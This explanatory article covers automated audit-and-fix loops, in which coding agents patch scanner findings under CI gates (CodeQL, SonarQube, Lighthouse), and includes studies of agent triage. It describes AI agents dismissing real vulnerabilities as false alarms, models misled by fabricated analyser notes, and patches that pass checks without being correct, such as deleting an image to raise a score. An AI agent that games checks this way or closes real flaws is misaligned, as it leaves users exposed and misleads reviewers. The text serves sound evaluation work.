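# Automated audits, AI coding agents and score gates: how audit-and-fix loops work, fail and should be evaluated

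## What is an audit-and-fix loop?

An audit-and-fix loop is a software pipeline in which an automated check reports problems in a program, a coding agent edits the program to fix them, and the check runs again. This repeats until the check passes or a budget of time, money or attempts runs out. Software teams use these loops mainly for security flaws, code quality and web accessibility. In many loops, the final result also determines whether the edited code can be merged into the main version of the program. The people running the loop then use the same check to guide the agent and to evaluate its work.

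### A small example

A web application looks up a user by name. One line of Python pastes the name, exactly as the visitor typed it, into a database query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)
```

A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by database commands can make the database run those commands, an attack known as SQL injection. The example comes from *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, which documents a rule in CodeQL, GitHub's security scanner. The rule traces data from a source (here the web request) to a sink (the call that executes the query) and raises an alert if nothing along the way makes the data safe.

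An audit is an automated check of code or a running page. It reports rule violations, a score, or both. A finding is a single reported violation, with its rule and location. Developers also call findings alerts or warnings.

Next, a coding agent receives the finding. Ge, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models*, describe coding agents as systems that complete programming tasks on their own through shell commands, file operations and test runs. A language model chooses each step. Here the agent has one line to change:

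```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", username)
```

The query and the name now reach the database library separately, and the library does the quoting. Whatever the visitor types remains a name.

The agent submits its edit as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it enters the shared code. Continuous integration (CI) builds the program, runs its tests and repeats the audits on every pull request. The gate is the CI rule that blocks a pull request unless its audit result meets a stated condition. For example, if the team allows no open security findings and the edit reduces the count from one to zero, the gate lets the change through. The threshold is the value at which the gate switches from fail to pass, which is zero findings in this case, or perhaps 90 out of 100 for an audit that returns a score. A change that passes the gate is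 not necessarily merged. Pull requests from GitHub's own cloud agent are subject to any checks the project requires, and GitHub also requires a human to review and merge them.

The scanner can also flag harmless code. If the application had already checked the name against a fixed list of permitted names, the original line would have been safe, but a scanner that didn't recognise the check would still have flagged it. A finding that corresponds to no real problem in its context is called a false positive. For *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 versions of Java projects, each with a known vulnerability. The ten noisiest rules produced 19,456 alerts that did not match the known flaw, about 116 per version. Some of these alerts could point to other flaws, so the sample of 500 reported paths and locations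 that the researchers read by hand is better evidence. In 36.6% of the sample, the code had already constrained or cleaned the data and the scanner had missed it. In another 29.4%, the reported behaviour was harmless in its context.

Developers can silence a false positive with a suppression, which is a comment or setting that tells the audit to ignore it. An agent in a loop receives false positives in the same form as real findings, and may rewrite correct code to remove them.

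### What the verdict rests on

CodeQL checks a program by applying prewritten rules to its source code, without running it. Most other security scanners work the same way, as do linters, which look for common mistakes and poor style. *Fixed or Deleted?*, a 2026 study of how agents repair rule violations, compared nine free tools of this kind, including Semgrep, SonarQube, Pylint and ESLint. Given the same code, rules and settings, such a tool should return the same findings each time. That suits a loop, because when a finding disappears, somebody can trace it to a change. However, these tools catch only the patterns their rules describe, which may not cover a project's custom login check.

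Other audits need the program to run. WAVE, an accessibility checker, examines a web page after the browser has applied its scripts and styles, because a fragment of source code can't show whether the finished text will stand out from its background. WebAIM (2025), the accessibility organisation behind WAVE, found low-contrast text on 79.1% of a million home pages. Google's Lighthouse measures pages in a similar way. Ordinary test suites are also audits of this kind, since they run the program and compare its output with the expected output. The results cover only how the page or program behaved during the run, and only the properties that a tool can measure. WebAIM warns that a page without detected errors may still be inaccessible. HTTP Archive, which runs Lighthouse across 17 million sites a month, cites a GOV.UK comparison in which every popular tool detected less than half of the accessibility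 errors.

A language model can also act as the auditor by reading the code and giving an opinion. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents searched command-line programs for security defects by reading the code, and could also use static analysers and memory checkers. Another agent repaired the defects they reported, and the process repeated until no findings of high or medium severity remained. The smallest programs needed one or two rounds, while the build tool `make` needed fourteen. Some repairs introduced new faults, and in some later rounds the auditing agents found defects that had been missed earlier.

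*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a comparable process in a codebase of 717,000 lines, where the agent compared the code with a written specification over 17 cycles and made 116 corrections. The first three cycles produced 10, 12 and 9 corrections, the fourth 21 and the fifth only 2, before the count rose again to 7 and 8. Stopping after the fifth cycle because the agent was finding so little would therefore have been premature. However, a model can also find problems that no written rule covers. One agent in the study of command-line programs found that a file-transfer client could print a remote server's replies directly to the user's terminal.

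### Plausible and correct patches

Two candidate repairs of the database query differ by a pair of quotation marks:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", username)
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'", username)
```

Both versions give the name to the library separately from the query. Most database libraries add their own quotation marks, so hand-written marks around the placeholder pair up with them and end the quoted text early. What the visitor typed then runs as part of the query, which is why GitHub labels the version with the extra marks as bad. An audit that checked only for user input joined to a query string in Python would pass both versions.

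Research on automated program repair distinguishes plausible patches from correct ones. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) defines a patch as plausible if it passes all the tests given to the repair tool, and as correct if a person has analysed it and judged it correct. Because the tests cover only part of the intended behaviour, a plausible patch may fail a new test. In an audit-and-fix loop, the checks include the audit as well as the tests. A plausible patch then passes every check, whether or not the patch is right, while a correct patch removes the real problem and keeps the intended behaviour.

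Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users, depend on a text description of each image. WebAIM found that 13.4% of images with a description had a questionable or repetitive one, such as the word "image" or a file name. An accessibility rule that checks only whether a description exists would accept these, even though users would learn little from them.

Plausible and correct patches both pass the loop's checks, so rerunning those checks cannot tell them apart. That requires an independent oracle, a way to judge correctness without using the audit that guided the agent. The oracle can be a live attack on the repaired program, separate tests or expert review.

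### From lint rewrites to agents

Linters offered automatic fixes long before language models could write code. Whoever writes a rule also writes its fix, and the tool applies that fix wherever it finds a violation. Facebook's *Getafix* gives the example of a Java program that creates an exception, an error signal, without the keyword that raises it. Adding the keyword is nearly always the right fix, whatever the surrounding code does. Prewritten fixes don't work when the right fix depends on context.

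*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) presented GenProg, a tool that searched for a fix instead of applying a ready-made rewrite. GenProg deleted statements in a faulty program, swapped them, or inserted copies of statements from elsewhere in the same program. It scored each variant by the tests it passed and bred new variants from the better ones. It stopped at the first variant that passed every test, then removed the edits that made no difference. It repaired ten C programs, totalling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average.

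The paper's opening example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers but loops forever if the first is zero. A variant that only prints the second number passes the failing test, yet for 1071 and 1029 it prints 1029 instead of 21. The method therefore also uses tests for behaviour that the repair must preserve. These tests did not rule out every wrong patch. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts a later study by Qi and colleagues, who found that the overwhelming majority of plausible patches from GenProg and two similar tools were wrong.

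Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* (2018) introduced SapFix, which brought automated repair to a large commercial codebase. The tool generated fixes for crashes in Facebook's Android app. It could undo the change that had caused a crash, apply a template from past human fixes, or try small mutations of the faulty statement. It then checked that the program compiled, that the crash was gone and that no new crash had appeared. SapFix could not deploy a fix without an engineer's approval.

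Getafix, a companion tool, learned its templates from thousands of earlier edits by Facebook's engineers, including enough of the surrounding code to tell where each template fitted. It also worked directly from an audit, using warnings from Infer, the company's static analyser. In a trial on about 2,000 warnings in Instagram's code, Getafix produced patches for 1,077 (about 53%) that compiled and removed the warning, which makes them plausible patches by the definition above. In a separate trial on about 200 small past fixes, which came closer to testing correctness, Facebook found that the tool's first choice exactly matched the human fix in about a quarter of cases. That share is better read as a lower bound, because a patch that differs from the human one may still be correct.

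GitHub's suggested fixes of March 2024 used a language model instead of the templates. According to GitHub's *Found means fixed*, the service covered more than 90% of CodeQL's alert types in four languages. It could propose changes across several files, add dependencies and explain the repair in plain words. The developer then accepted, edited or dismissed the proposal. GitHub said that, with little or no editing, its suggestions could resolve more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities found. That is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it doesn't show how many of the repairs an outside expert would have called correct.

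With these suggestions, the developer still had to start each step, but the agents of 2025 and 2026 run the audit themselves. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) explains that, since October 2025, the company's agent has scanned its own new code with CodeQL, checked for leaked passwords and keys, requested a review from a language model, and tried to fix any problems found before finishing the pull request. The agent therefore combines fixed rules with a model's judgement. It also runs the project's tests and linter. Administrators can turn off individual tools, for instance if CodeQL takes too long, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026).

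By June 2026 the same checks covered agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). A month later GitHub extended the cycle to any scanning alert that a developer assigns to the agent (*Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview*, 2026).

Research prototypes took the same approach but differ in what they accept as success. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, lists SecureFixAgent, which reruns the Python scanner Bandit after each patch, and CodeCureAgent, which accepts a repair only if the program builds, the original warning is gone, no new warnings have replaced it, and the tests pass. In *ProdPilot* (2026), a system that prepares AI-written projects for release, the rule's checker determines whether each fix worked, regardless of what the agent claims. The design follows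 from earlier experiments in which models were poor at spotting their own errors but repaired them well when given concrete feedback.

### Why the loop spread

GitHub marketed its 2024 suggestions as a remedy for "application security debt", the growing stock of known vulnerabilities that organisations have not repaired. GitHub has a commercial reason to stress this backlog, but the security workload has also grown at OpenSSL, the open-source project behind much of the internet's encryption. OpenSSL received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and has since received as many as 70, according to the project's contribution to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Over twelve months, a little more than 400 reports led to 43 published vulnerabilities. Each of the other reports still took an engineer's time, sometimes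 more than a real flaw would have, because it is often harder to show that a weakness can't be exploited than that it can. An agent that writes patches does only part of this work, since someone must still decide which reports need a patch.

Web accessibility audits also find more errors than get fixed. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports an average of 56.1 detected errors per home page in the 2026 survey, up from 51 a year earlier.

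None of these figures compares the number of findings a scanner raises in an organisation with the number its staff repair, which would directly test the backlog argument. Even so, the pressure to repair faster is clear. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite press reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. They also mention outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking things.

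## How does a finding become a merged patch?

Most audit-and-fix loops follow the same sequence, whichever scanner raises the findings and whichever agent writes the patches:

```
report = run_audit(code)
for each finding in remove_duplicates(convert(report)):
    if triage(finding, code) is not "real":
        hand the finding to a person and go to the next one
    context  = gather_context(finding, code)
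    feedback = none
    repeat at most MAX_ATTEMPTS times:
        patched  = agent_edit(code, finding, context, feedback)
        feedback = first failure among: build, original finding gone,

no new finding, tests pass
        if nothing failed:
            open a pull request for a person to review and merge
            go to the next finding
    report "could not fix", with the last feedback
```

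### From scanner report to patch

The loop starts either when a person assigns a finding to the agent or automatically when a scan finishes. A developer who assigns a finding has usually looked at it and thinks it is worth fixing. When a scan starts the loop, software has to select which findings to fix.

Scanners lay out their reports differently, so the loop first converts them to a common format. The usual choice is SARIF (Static Analysis Results Interchange Format), an open standard that stores findings as structured text. The core of a SARIF record for the username query would look something like this:

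```json
{
  "ruleId": "py/sql-injection",
  "level": "error",
  "message": { "text": "This SQL query depends on a user-provided value." },
  "locations": [ { "physicalLocation": {
      "artifactLocation": { "uri": "app/users.py" },
      "region": { "startLine": 12 } } } ]
}
```

The record can also list each step the data took from the web request to the database call. Some tools add a fingerprint, a short code computed from the finding and the lines around it. This helps the next scan match an old finding when edits higher up in the file have changed its line number.

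Two scanners often report the same flaw. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026), a worked example with the scanners Semgrep and Bandit, groups reports of the same category of problem at the same place in the code. It also records the exact version of the project and a checksum of each file. If the code has changed since the scan, the repair agent has instructions to stop and ask for a review.

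Agreement between scanners is weak evidence that a finding is real. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) ran four scanners on a public benchmark that includes 1,325 harmless Java test cases. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged the same 710 of them. Because the tools make similar mistakes, a loop that ranked findings by how many scanners reported them would put many false positives at the top.

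To fix a finding that survives triage, the agent needs more context than the flagged line. OpenAI's *Fix and verify security findings*, the guide to security repairs with its Codex agent, recommends supplying the source, the sink, the attacker's input, the affected files, a command for checking the result and, if one exists, a reproducer (a script or set of steps that triggers the flaw). OpenAI also tells the agent to ask before guessing a product policy. For instance, the company decides whether support staff may read a customer's messages, and the agent may not find that decision in the code.

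In its guide, OpenAI asks for the smallest safe change and says reviewers should reject broad rewrites, unrelated clean-up and anything that weakens another security control. It also recommends a separate task for each finding, whereas GitHub lets developers bundle several alerts into one pull request. Bundling means fewer pull requests, but each takes longer to check, and when a test fails it is harder to tell which repair caused the failure.

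### What the patch has to pass

The usual acceptance conditions are the four that CodeCureAgent, the research prototype mentioned earlier, applies to its repairs. Each catches a different kind of error:

- The project builds. This catches broken syntax, missing files and mismatched types, at least in languages with a compiler. In Python, many such errors appear only when the faulty line runs, so the tests have to catch them.
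- The original finding is gone. This catches a patch that changes the wrong line, or that closes one route to the dangerous call and leaves another open.
- No new finding appears. This catches a patch that swaps one violation for another. An agent might repair the username query but also write the unfiltered name to a log file, which can raise an alert of its own.
- The tests pass. This catches lost behaviour. If the agent deletes the username lookup altogether, the project may still build, the finding disappears and nothing new takes its place. A test that looks up a known user would fail.

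The repeat audit has to use the same rules and settings as the first one, or a finding may disappear only because the audit no longer checks for it. The loop also needs the original report as a baseline for identifying new findings. Otherwise, it would attribute every old problem in the project to the agent.

When a condition fails, the agent receives the failure message, such as a compiler error, the remaining alert or the name of the failing test. ProdPilot also relies on this kind of concrete feedback.

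An agent can't fix some findings on its own, because the right fix may need a new version of an outside library or a decision about access permissions. The attempt limit stops the agent from spending money on these findings indefinitely, and the "could not fix" exit keeps them on record. OpenAI's sample instructions for CI include this exit by telling Codex to continue until each finding has a verified fix or an explanation of why it has none. A team would still want a numerical limit, since an agent can keep trying for a long time before it concludes that it has failed.

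### Designs from GitHub, GitLab, OpenAI and Google

GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, GitLab's *Agentic SAST Vulnerability Resolution* and Google's *Automate Lighthouse audits with AI agents* describe three more designs. SAST stands for static application security testing, the kind of scanning CodeQL does. A merge request is GitLab's name for a pull request.

| Design | What starts it | What runs again after the edit | Who merges |
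|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic autofix (GitHub) | A developer assigns one or more alerts, on the website or through an API | CodeQL, with its standard set of security queries | A person, after reviewing a draft pull request |
| Vulnerability resolution (GitLab) | A finished scan of the default branch, for high and critical findings; a person, for any severity | The project's pipeline, including tests and security scans | A person, after reviewing a merge request |
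| Fix-finding (OpenAI Codex) | A person, or a CI job that scans a proposed change | The reproducer or best available exploit check, new regression tests, checks of legitimate use, nearby bypass attempts and relevant project tests | A person, through the team's normal code review |
| Lighthouse for agents (Google) | A developer's request to a coding agent | No repeat audit prescribed | No merge step described |

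GitHub's documentation still labels agentic autofix as a public preview. A fix typically takes two to four minutes. The pull request explains why the change closes the alert and lists the agent's validation steps. The developer can ask for further changes in a comment. In September GitHub extended the feature to code quality findings. According to GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix*, developers can assign up to 25 of these at once. The agent validates its own changes and opens a pull request, which a person reviews and merges.

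GitHub said in its July announcement that the agent reruns "the original analysis" before it opens a pull request, for alerts from both CodeQL and other companies' scanners. According to GitHub's documentation, however, the agent reruns CodeQL with the standard queries, so GitHub can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from a team's custom queries or the extended security set. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for other companies' alerts. In these cases the agent may open a pull request without checking that the original finding is gone, so a team that relies on these queries or scanners needs to rerun them in CI.

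GitLab's loop can run without a request from a developer. After a scan, a model separately checks for false positives, and GitLab creates a fix automatically only if the model has not rated the finding a likely or possible false positive. GitLab (2026), which made the feature generally available in April, wrote that "confirmed true positives" go on to repair. That overstates what the check establishes, because a finding can pass it without anyone having shown that the flaw is real.

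The merge request contains an explanation and a confidence score, and the pipeline starts automatically. In a post of 28 October, GitLab (2026) said that the pipeline checks for regressions and repeats the security scans, and that the results appear in the same merge request as the patch. GitLab's *SAST Vulnerability Resolution Flow* advises that security professionals review the results.

OpenAI separates the steps more strictly for a developer working in its findings workspace. Codex first writes the patch as a separate file, without changing the project's code. The developer reads the patch, applies it and then starts the verification. Even if verification succeeds, the developer has to read the results, including anything that remains unproven, and give a reason for closing the finding. In CI, a single run scans the proposed change, attempts a repair for every finding and returns the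 patches along with any findings it couldn't fix.

Rerunning a reproducer tests whether the attack still works, which a repeat scan can't do. But OpenAI promises this only where feasible, and Codex may have written the new regression tests itself. If its patch is based on a wrong diagnosis of the flaw, its tests may be based on the same one.

Google's setup is much looser. A developer might ask how to improve a page's accessibility "as measured by Lighthouse". The agent audits the page in Chrome and suggests edits for problems such as weak colour contrast. It can also open pages from the developer's own computer. Google describes no acceptance conditions. A team would have to add the second audit, the tests and the gate to turn this into a full loop.

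### Triage: when the agent calls a finding false

An agent can close a finding without changing the code by labeling it a false positive. If triage keeps a false alarm, the agent wastes an attempt or rewrites harmless code, but the tests and the reviewer can still catch a bad edit. If triage dismisses a real flaw, there is no patch to review. The number of open findings still falls as if the flaw had been fixed, so a gate that counts them would pass.

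In OpenAI's Semgrep and Bandit example, a managing agent sends each finding to a specialist in injection, authentication or configuration. A separate validator then marks the finding as confirmed, not actionable or in need of review. If a missing fact could change the verdict, the finding must stay in review. Ordinary Python code enforces this rule even when the validator disagrees with the specialist.

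One finding concerned a database query built from a visitor's ID. The validator dismissed it because the program had already rejected any ID containing characters other than digits. Another concerned a login token whose signature the program didn't check. A different service had approved the token first, but its code was not among the files under review, so the finding stayed in review because nobody could tell whether that service checked the signature. Of ten findings, the process confirmed six, dismissed two and left two open. Only confirmed findings can go into the repair instructions, which a person reads before giving them to Codex. OpenAI used five files from deliberately vulnerable applications and did not score the verdicts against known answers, so the example shows how the procedure works but provides little evidence of its accuracy.

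Xiong and Zhang measured how accurately AI agents judge scanner warnings. They combined each of three agent frameworks (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) with each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat) and tested them on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java test cases. Initially, 98.3% of the harmless cases had a warning from at least one of four scanners. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 reduced this to 6.3%, while the same model with a single prompt and no tools reduced it to 23.0%. With DeepSeek Chat, none of the frameworks beat the single prompt, which left warnings on 11.2% of the harmless cases.

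Much of SWE-agent's advantage came from reading beyond the flagged test case. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 false alarms that the agent had recognised and the single prompt had not. In just over half, the agent had opened at least one other file. In one of these, the supposed visitor input was actually a fixed word returned by a helper class.

The researchers then gave the same combination the 1,415 cases that did contain a vulnerability. It dismissed 314 of them, or 22.25% of the runs it completed. The dismissal rate varied widely by type of flaw. The agent dismissed 1.1% of the SQL injections and 2.4% of the command injections, where it could follow an attacker's data through the code. It dismissed 77.2% of the weak cryptography cases and 84.5% of the weak hashing cases. Identifying these flaws depends on knowing that an algorithm is too weak for its purpose, and the agent sometimes treated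 the alerts as only advice on good practice.

Xiong and Zhang also tested agents on 50 CodeQL alerts from real Java projects, 31 of them false. In its completed runs, OpenHands with GPT-5 recognised 93.3% of the false alarms, the highest share in the study, but the paper's percentages imply that it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities. With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands dismissed 2 of 19 real vulnerabilities but recognised only 67.7% of the false alarms. With DeepSeek Chat, it dismissed none and recognised 38.7%. A team that chose its triage agent by the share of false alarms removed would therefore have picked one that dismissed most of the real vulnerabilities. The sample is small, though, and one researcher labelled 48 of the alerts by hand.

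Other studies report much better results. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) evaluated several methods on software from Tencent and found that those combining static analysis with a language model removed 94% to 98% of false positives while keeping most of the real bugs.

Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, tried to reduce mistakes by asking the same model several times whether an alert was a real bug. They either checked whether the verdicts agreed or had the model compare the reasoning from each run and choose a verdict. With these methods, the mid-tier models flagged at least 98% of real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of false alarms on each of three test suites.

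Some of that success could come from memorized test cases. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from cases in Juliet, one of the public suites, and found that OpenAI's o4-mini could often still tell which case it was. They therefore base their general claims mainly on another suite, FormAI, which they scored against their own unpublished judgements. They also had a model write programs to trigger the reported flaw. A validity check rejected every such program aimed at a false alarm, so a program that passed was strong evidence of a real bug. If the model produced no valid program, the flaw could still be real.

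Asking the model again may not help if every run starts from the same misleading evidence. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with notes from a program analyser, some of them fabricated. Some fabricated notes listed a missing safety check as present, and others listed an existing check as missing. The first kind lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. The second kind never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. Repeating the experiment on seven more models showed the same pattern.

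Telling the model to be sceptical was unreliable. The best such instruction worked on the original functions but failed on new ones. Checking each note against the code in a separate call and showing the model which notes had failed helped more. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but another model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. The models saw each function in isolation, so an agent that can search the whole project might do better. Even so, a triage step should check a claim that code is safe at least as carefully as a claim that it is dangerous.

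### Leaving the verdict to a program analyser

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Evident, a system that leaves the verdict on each warning to a program analyser, Frama-C/Eva, instead of a language model. Dismissing a warning requires ruling out every run of the program that could trigger the bug, whereas one such run is enough to confirm it. Eva can rule them all out because it accounts for all the values a C program's variables could take. It is too slow to examine the whole Linux kernel this precisely, so the language model prepares a smaller problem for it.

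One example is an audio driver that reads a number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, and then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-item list. The check looks sufficient, and both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had missed the bug. The number is a signed 64-bit integer, so a negative value such as 17 − 2³² passes the check. The program then copies it into a 32-bit integer, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits. The result is 17, and the loop writes past the end of the list.

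Evident handles such a warning in three steps:

1. The model writes a harness, a small C program that sets up the driver's state and calls the relevant code. It may connect the parts of the driver, but it must leave numerical inputs free to take any value their type allows. In the audio driver, it can't assume that users only send numbers from 0 to 16.
2. Automatic checks test whether the inputs really are unrestricted, whether the analysis reaches the suspicious operation, and whether the harness skips part of the reported path. If a check fails, the model gets the diagnosis and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
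3. Eva analyses the accepted harness. Evident removes the warning only if Eva rules out the reported error. If Eva can't, or if the model never produces an acceptable harness, the warning stays for a person to inspect.

The researchers tested Evident on 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two systems that let the model decide, BugLens and OpenAI's Codex, all using GPT-5.5:

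| Method | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs lost (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

Evident has the lowest accuracy in the table because accuracy counts a false alarm left for a person as heavily as a lost bug. Telling Codex to be careful saved seven bugs and added only one false alarm, but Codex still lost more than a quarter of the real bugs. These losses are far higher than those Klieber and colleagues report, perhaps partly because a warning in a kernel driver often depends on code and settings elsewhere in the system.

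Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered. When the model could choose the input values and nobody checked the harness, the system removed 116 false alarms but lost nine bugs. In eight of the nine, the model had restricted an input too much. When the model saw Eva's results and made the final decision, it lost four bugs and removed 98 false alarms, fewer than Eva had removed without the model.

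With Evident, people still had to inspect 98 of the 200 warnings. Each case took about ten minutes to analyse, although a team can run many at once. The checks don't prove that a harness includes every dangerous run. Evident lost none of the 40 bugs, but that result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 7%, and 39 of the 40 came from a single detector.

The approach also needs a warning that includes an untrusted input, a path and an error that Eva can test for. The researchers evaluated it only on memory and integer errors in C. A weak hashing algorithm, the type of flaw that Xiong and Zhang's agent dismissed most often, causes no such error when the program runs, so a person still has to approve the dismissal of findings like that.

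## How does CI turn audit results into pass or fail?

An audit returns findings, a score or both. A short program compares this output with a rule the team has written and reports pass or fail to CI through its exit code, a number returned when the program ends. Zero means success, and any other number makes CI mark the check as failed. If the team requires that check, nobody can merge the pull request until it passes.

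Most teams use one or more of four types of rule:

- no findings above a stated severity
- a score at or above a threshold
- no worsening compared with the main branch, the shared version of the code
- conditions on new code only, meaning the lines that the pull request adds or changes

Lighthouse CI, the tool that runs Google's Lighthouse on each proposed change, accepts rules like these:

```json
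{
  "ci": { "assert": { "assertions": {
    "categories:accessibility": ["error", {"minScore": 0.9}],
    "image-alt": "error",
    "color-contrast": ["warn", {"maxLength": 5}]
  } } }
}
```

The first rule requires an accessibility score of 90, which Lighthouse stores as 0.9. The second requires a text description for every image. The third prints a warning if more than five elements have weak colour contrast, but doesn't block the change. According to Google's *Configuration*, the reference page for Lighthouse CI, a rule without options requires a perfect score of 1.

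### Working out a weighted score

The accessibility score is a weighted average of pass-or-fail checks, as Google's *Lighthouse accessibility score* explains. The weights follow the severity ratings of axe, an open-source accessibility checker. In Lighthouse's default settings file, which unpkg hosts along with other JavaScript packages, a minor problem generally weighs 1, a moderate one 3, a serious one 7 and a critical one 10. Experimental checks weigh nothing. Unlighthouse's *Lighthouse Accessibility Audit Guide* gives the formula:

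```
score = 100 × (weights of passed checks) / (weights of applicable checks)
```

Suppose five checks apply to a page:

| Check | Weight |
|---|---|
| Images have descriptions | 10 |
| Buttons have names | 10 |
| Text stands out from its background | 7 |
| Links have names | 7 |
| Headings follow in order | 3 |
| Total | 37 |

If the page's only image has no description, the score is 27/37, or 73. Adding a description raises it to 37/37, or 100. Deleting the image also gives 100, because the image check no longer applies and the score becomes 27/27. DebugBear, a web monitoring company, confirms that inapplicable checks don't affect the score and warns that the score may change when a check stops applying. Removing an image can be a legitimate edit, but the score is the same whether or not users needed the image.

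If only the heading check fails, the page scores 34/37, or 92, and passes a gate of 90. A page with one failed check passes that gate when the check's weight is no more than a tenth of the total weight of all applicable checks. That total must be at least 100 for a page to pass with one critical failure, 70 with one serious failure and 30 with one moderate failure. More checks apply to a page with forms, tables and videos than to a simple page, so the same missing description could make the simple page fail the gate while the complicated one passes.

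Lighthouse gives no partial credit within an accessibility check. If 40 images lack descriptions and an agent writes 39 good ones, the score stays at 73. On a page that already fails the image check, a pull request can add another undescribed image without lowering the score. Counting the affected elements avoids both problems. A team with 40 undescribed images could set `maxLength` to 40 and lower it as the agent adds descriptions.

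In another category, search engine optimisation, Lighthouse's developers gave an important check more weight so that its failure would not be diluted. The check tests whether search engines may index the page, and the nine other checks weigh 1 each. The developers wanted a failure of the indexing check to lower the score by at least 31%, so they solved w/(w + 9) = 0.31 and gave it a weight of 93/23, or about 4.04. A page that fails only this check scores 69. For accessibility, a team that wants a stricter result can add a separate rule, like the `image-alt` line above, for a check it considers essential.

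The performance score does give partial credit. The settings file assigns 30% to how long scripts stop the page from responding, 25% to how soon the main content appears, 25% to unexpected layout movement, and 10% each to two other loading measures. A page that scores 60 for how soon its main content appears and 100 for everything else gets 90, so it passes the gate even though visitors wait a long time for that content.

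An unchanged page's score can also move when the tool changes. Lighthouse 11 added 13 accessibility audits and updated all the weights. Version 13, released in October 2025, adjusted the accessibility weights again, according to the change log on Yarn's *lighthouse* page. Google's published weights also don't always match the settings file. The published table gives a weight of 10 to the check for missing headers in large data tables, but the settings file treats this check as experimental and gives it 0. A team that compares scores over time should keep the Lighthouse version fixed, and audit the main branch again whenever it upgrades.

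### What each gate lets through and blocks

Suppose the main branch contains the page above, with one undescribed image and a score of 73. Five pull requests would fare as follows:

| Pull request | No critical findings | Score of at least 90 | No more findings than main | No findings in changed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the image | Pass | Pass (100) | Pass | Pass |
| Corrects a spelling mistake elsewhere | Block | Block (73) | Pass | Pass |
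| Describes the image and adds a heading that skips a level | Pass | Pass (92) | Pass | Block |
| Adds a second undescribed image | Block | Block (73) | Block | Block |
| Deletes the image | Pass | Pass (100) | Pass | Pass |

The severity gate blocks the spelling correction because of an existing problem. On a project with many old findings, it would block every change until somebody fixed or suppressed them. False positives make this worse, because they block changes when the code has no real problem. The gate also lets through any number of findings below its severity limit, so its usefulness depends on whether the tool rates severity correctly for that program.

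A score gate likewise blocks unrelated work on a page that is already below the threshold. It also allows new failures as long as the score does not fall below the threshold. A page that scores 100 could gain the heading error, drop to 92 and still pass.

The gate against worsening allows the spelling correction, but its simplest form only compares totals. A pull request that removes three unused variables and adds one SQL injection vulnerability reduces the total by two, so it passes. A better version matches individual findings, by fingerprint or a similar method, and blocks any that are absent from the main branch. It can still mistake an old finding for a new one if an edit changes the surrounding code too much for the tool to match it.

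SonarQube's default gate, Sonar way, applies its conditions to new code because Sonar, the company behind the tool, wants developers to keep that code to a high standard instead of spending a lot of effort on old code. Sonar's *Understanding quality gates* lists four requirements: no new issues, a review of every new security hotspot (code that needs a person to judge the risk), test coverage of at least 80%, and no more than 3% duplicated code. Sonar is phasing out hotspots and converting their rules into ordinary security findings. For a pull request, new code means whatever differs from the branch it will merge into, and the gate ignores conditions on the rest of the project.

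Coverage is the share of code that the tests run. In a small change, one untested line can be enough to fail the coverage condition. If a pull request adds four lines and the tests run three of them, coverage is 75% and the change fails. SonarQube therefore ignores the coverage condition until there are at least 20 new lines to cover, and the duplication condition until there are at least 20 new lines. Administrators can turn this exception off. The exception matters in an audit-and-fix loop because many repairs are short. The repair to the username query changes one line, so with the default settings it could pass even if no test runs the new line.

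Teams can also replace the ban on new issues with a requirement for A ratings in reliability, security and maintainability. Sonar warns that these ratings still let some problems into the codebase, whereas a limit of zero issues does not. However, that limit can block only issues that SonarQube can detect.

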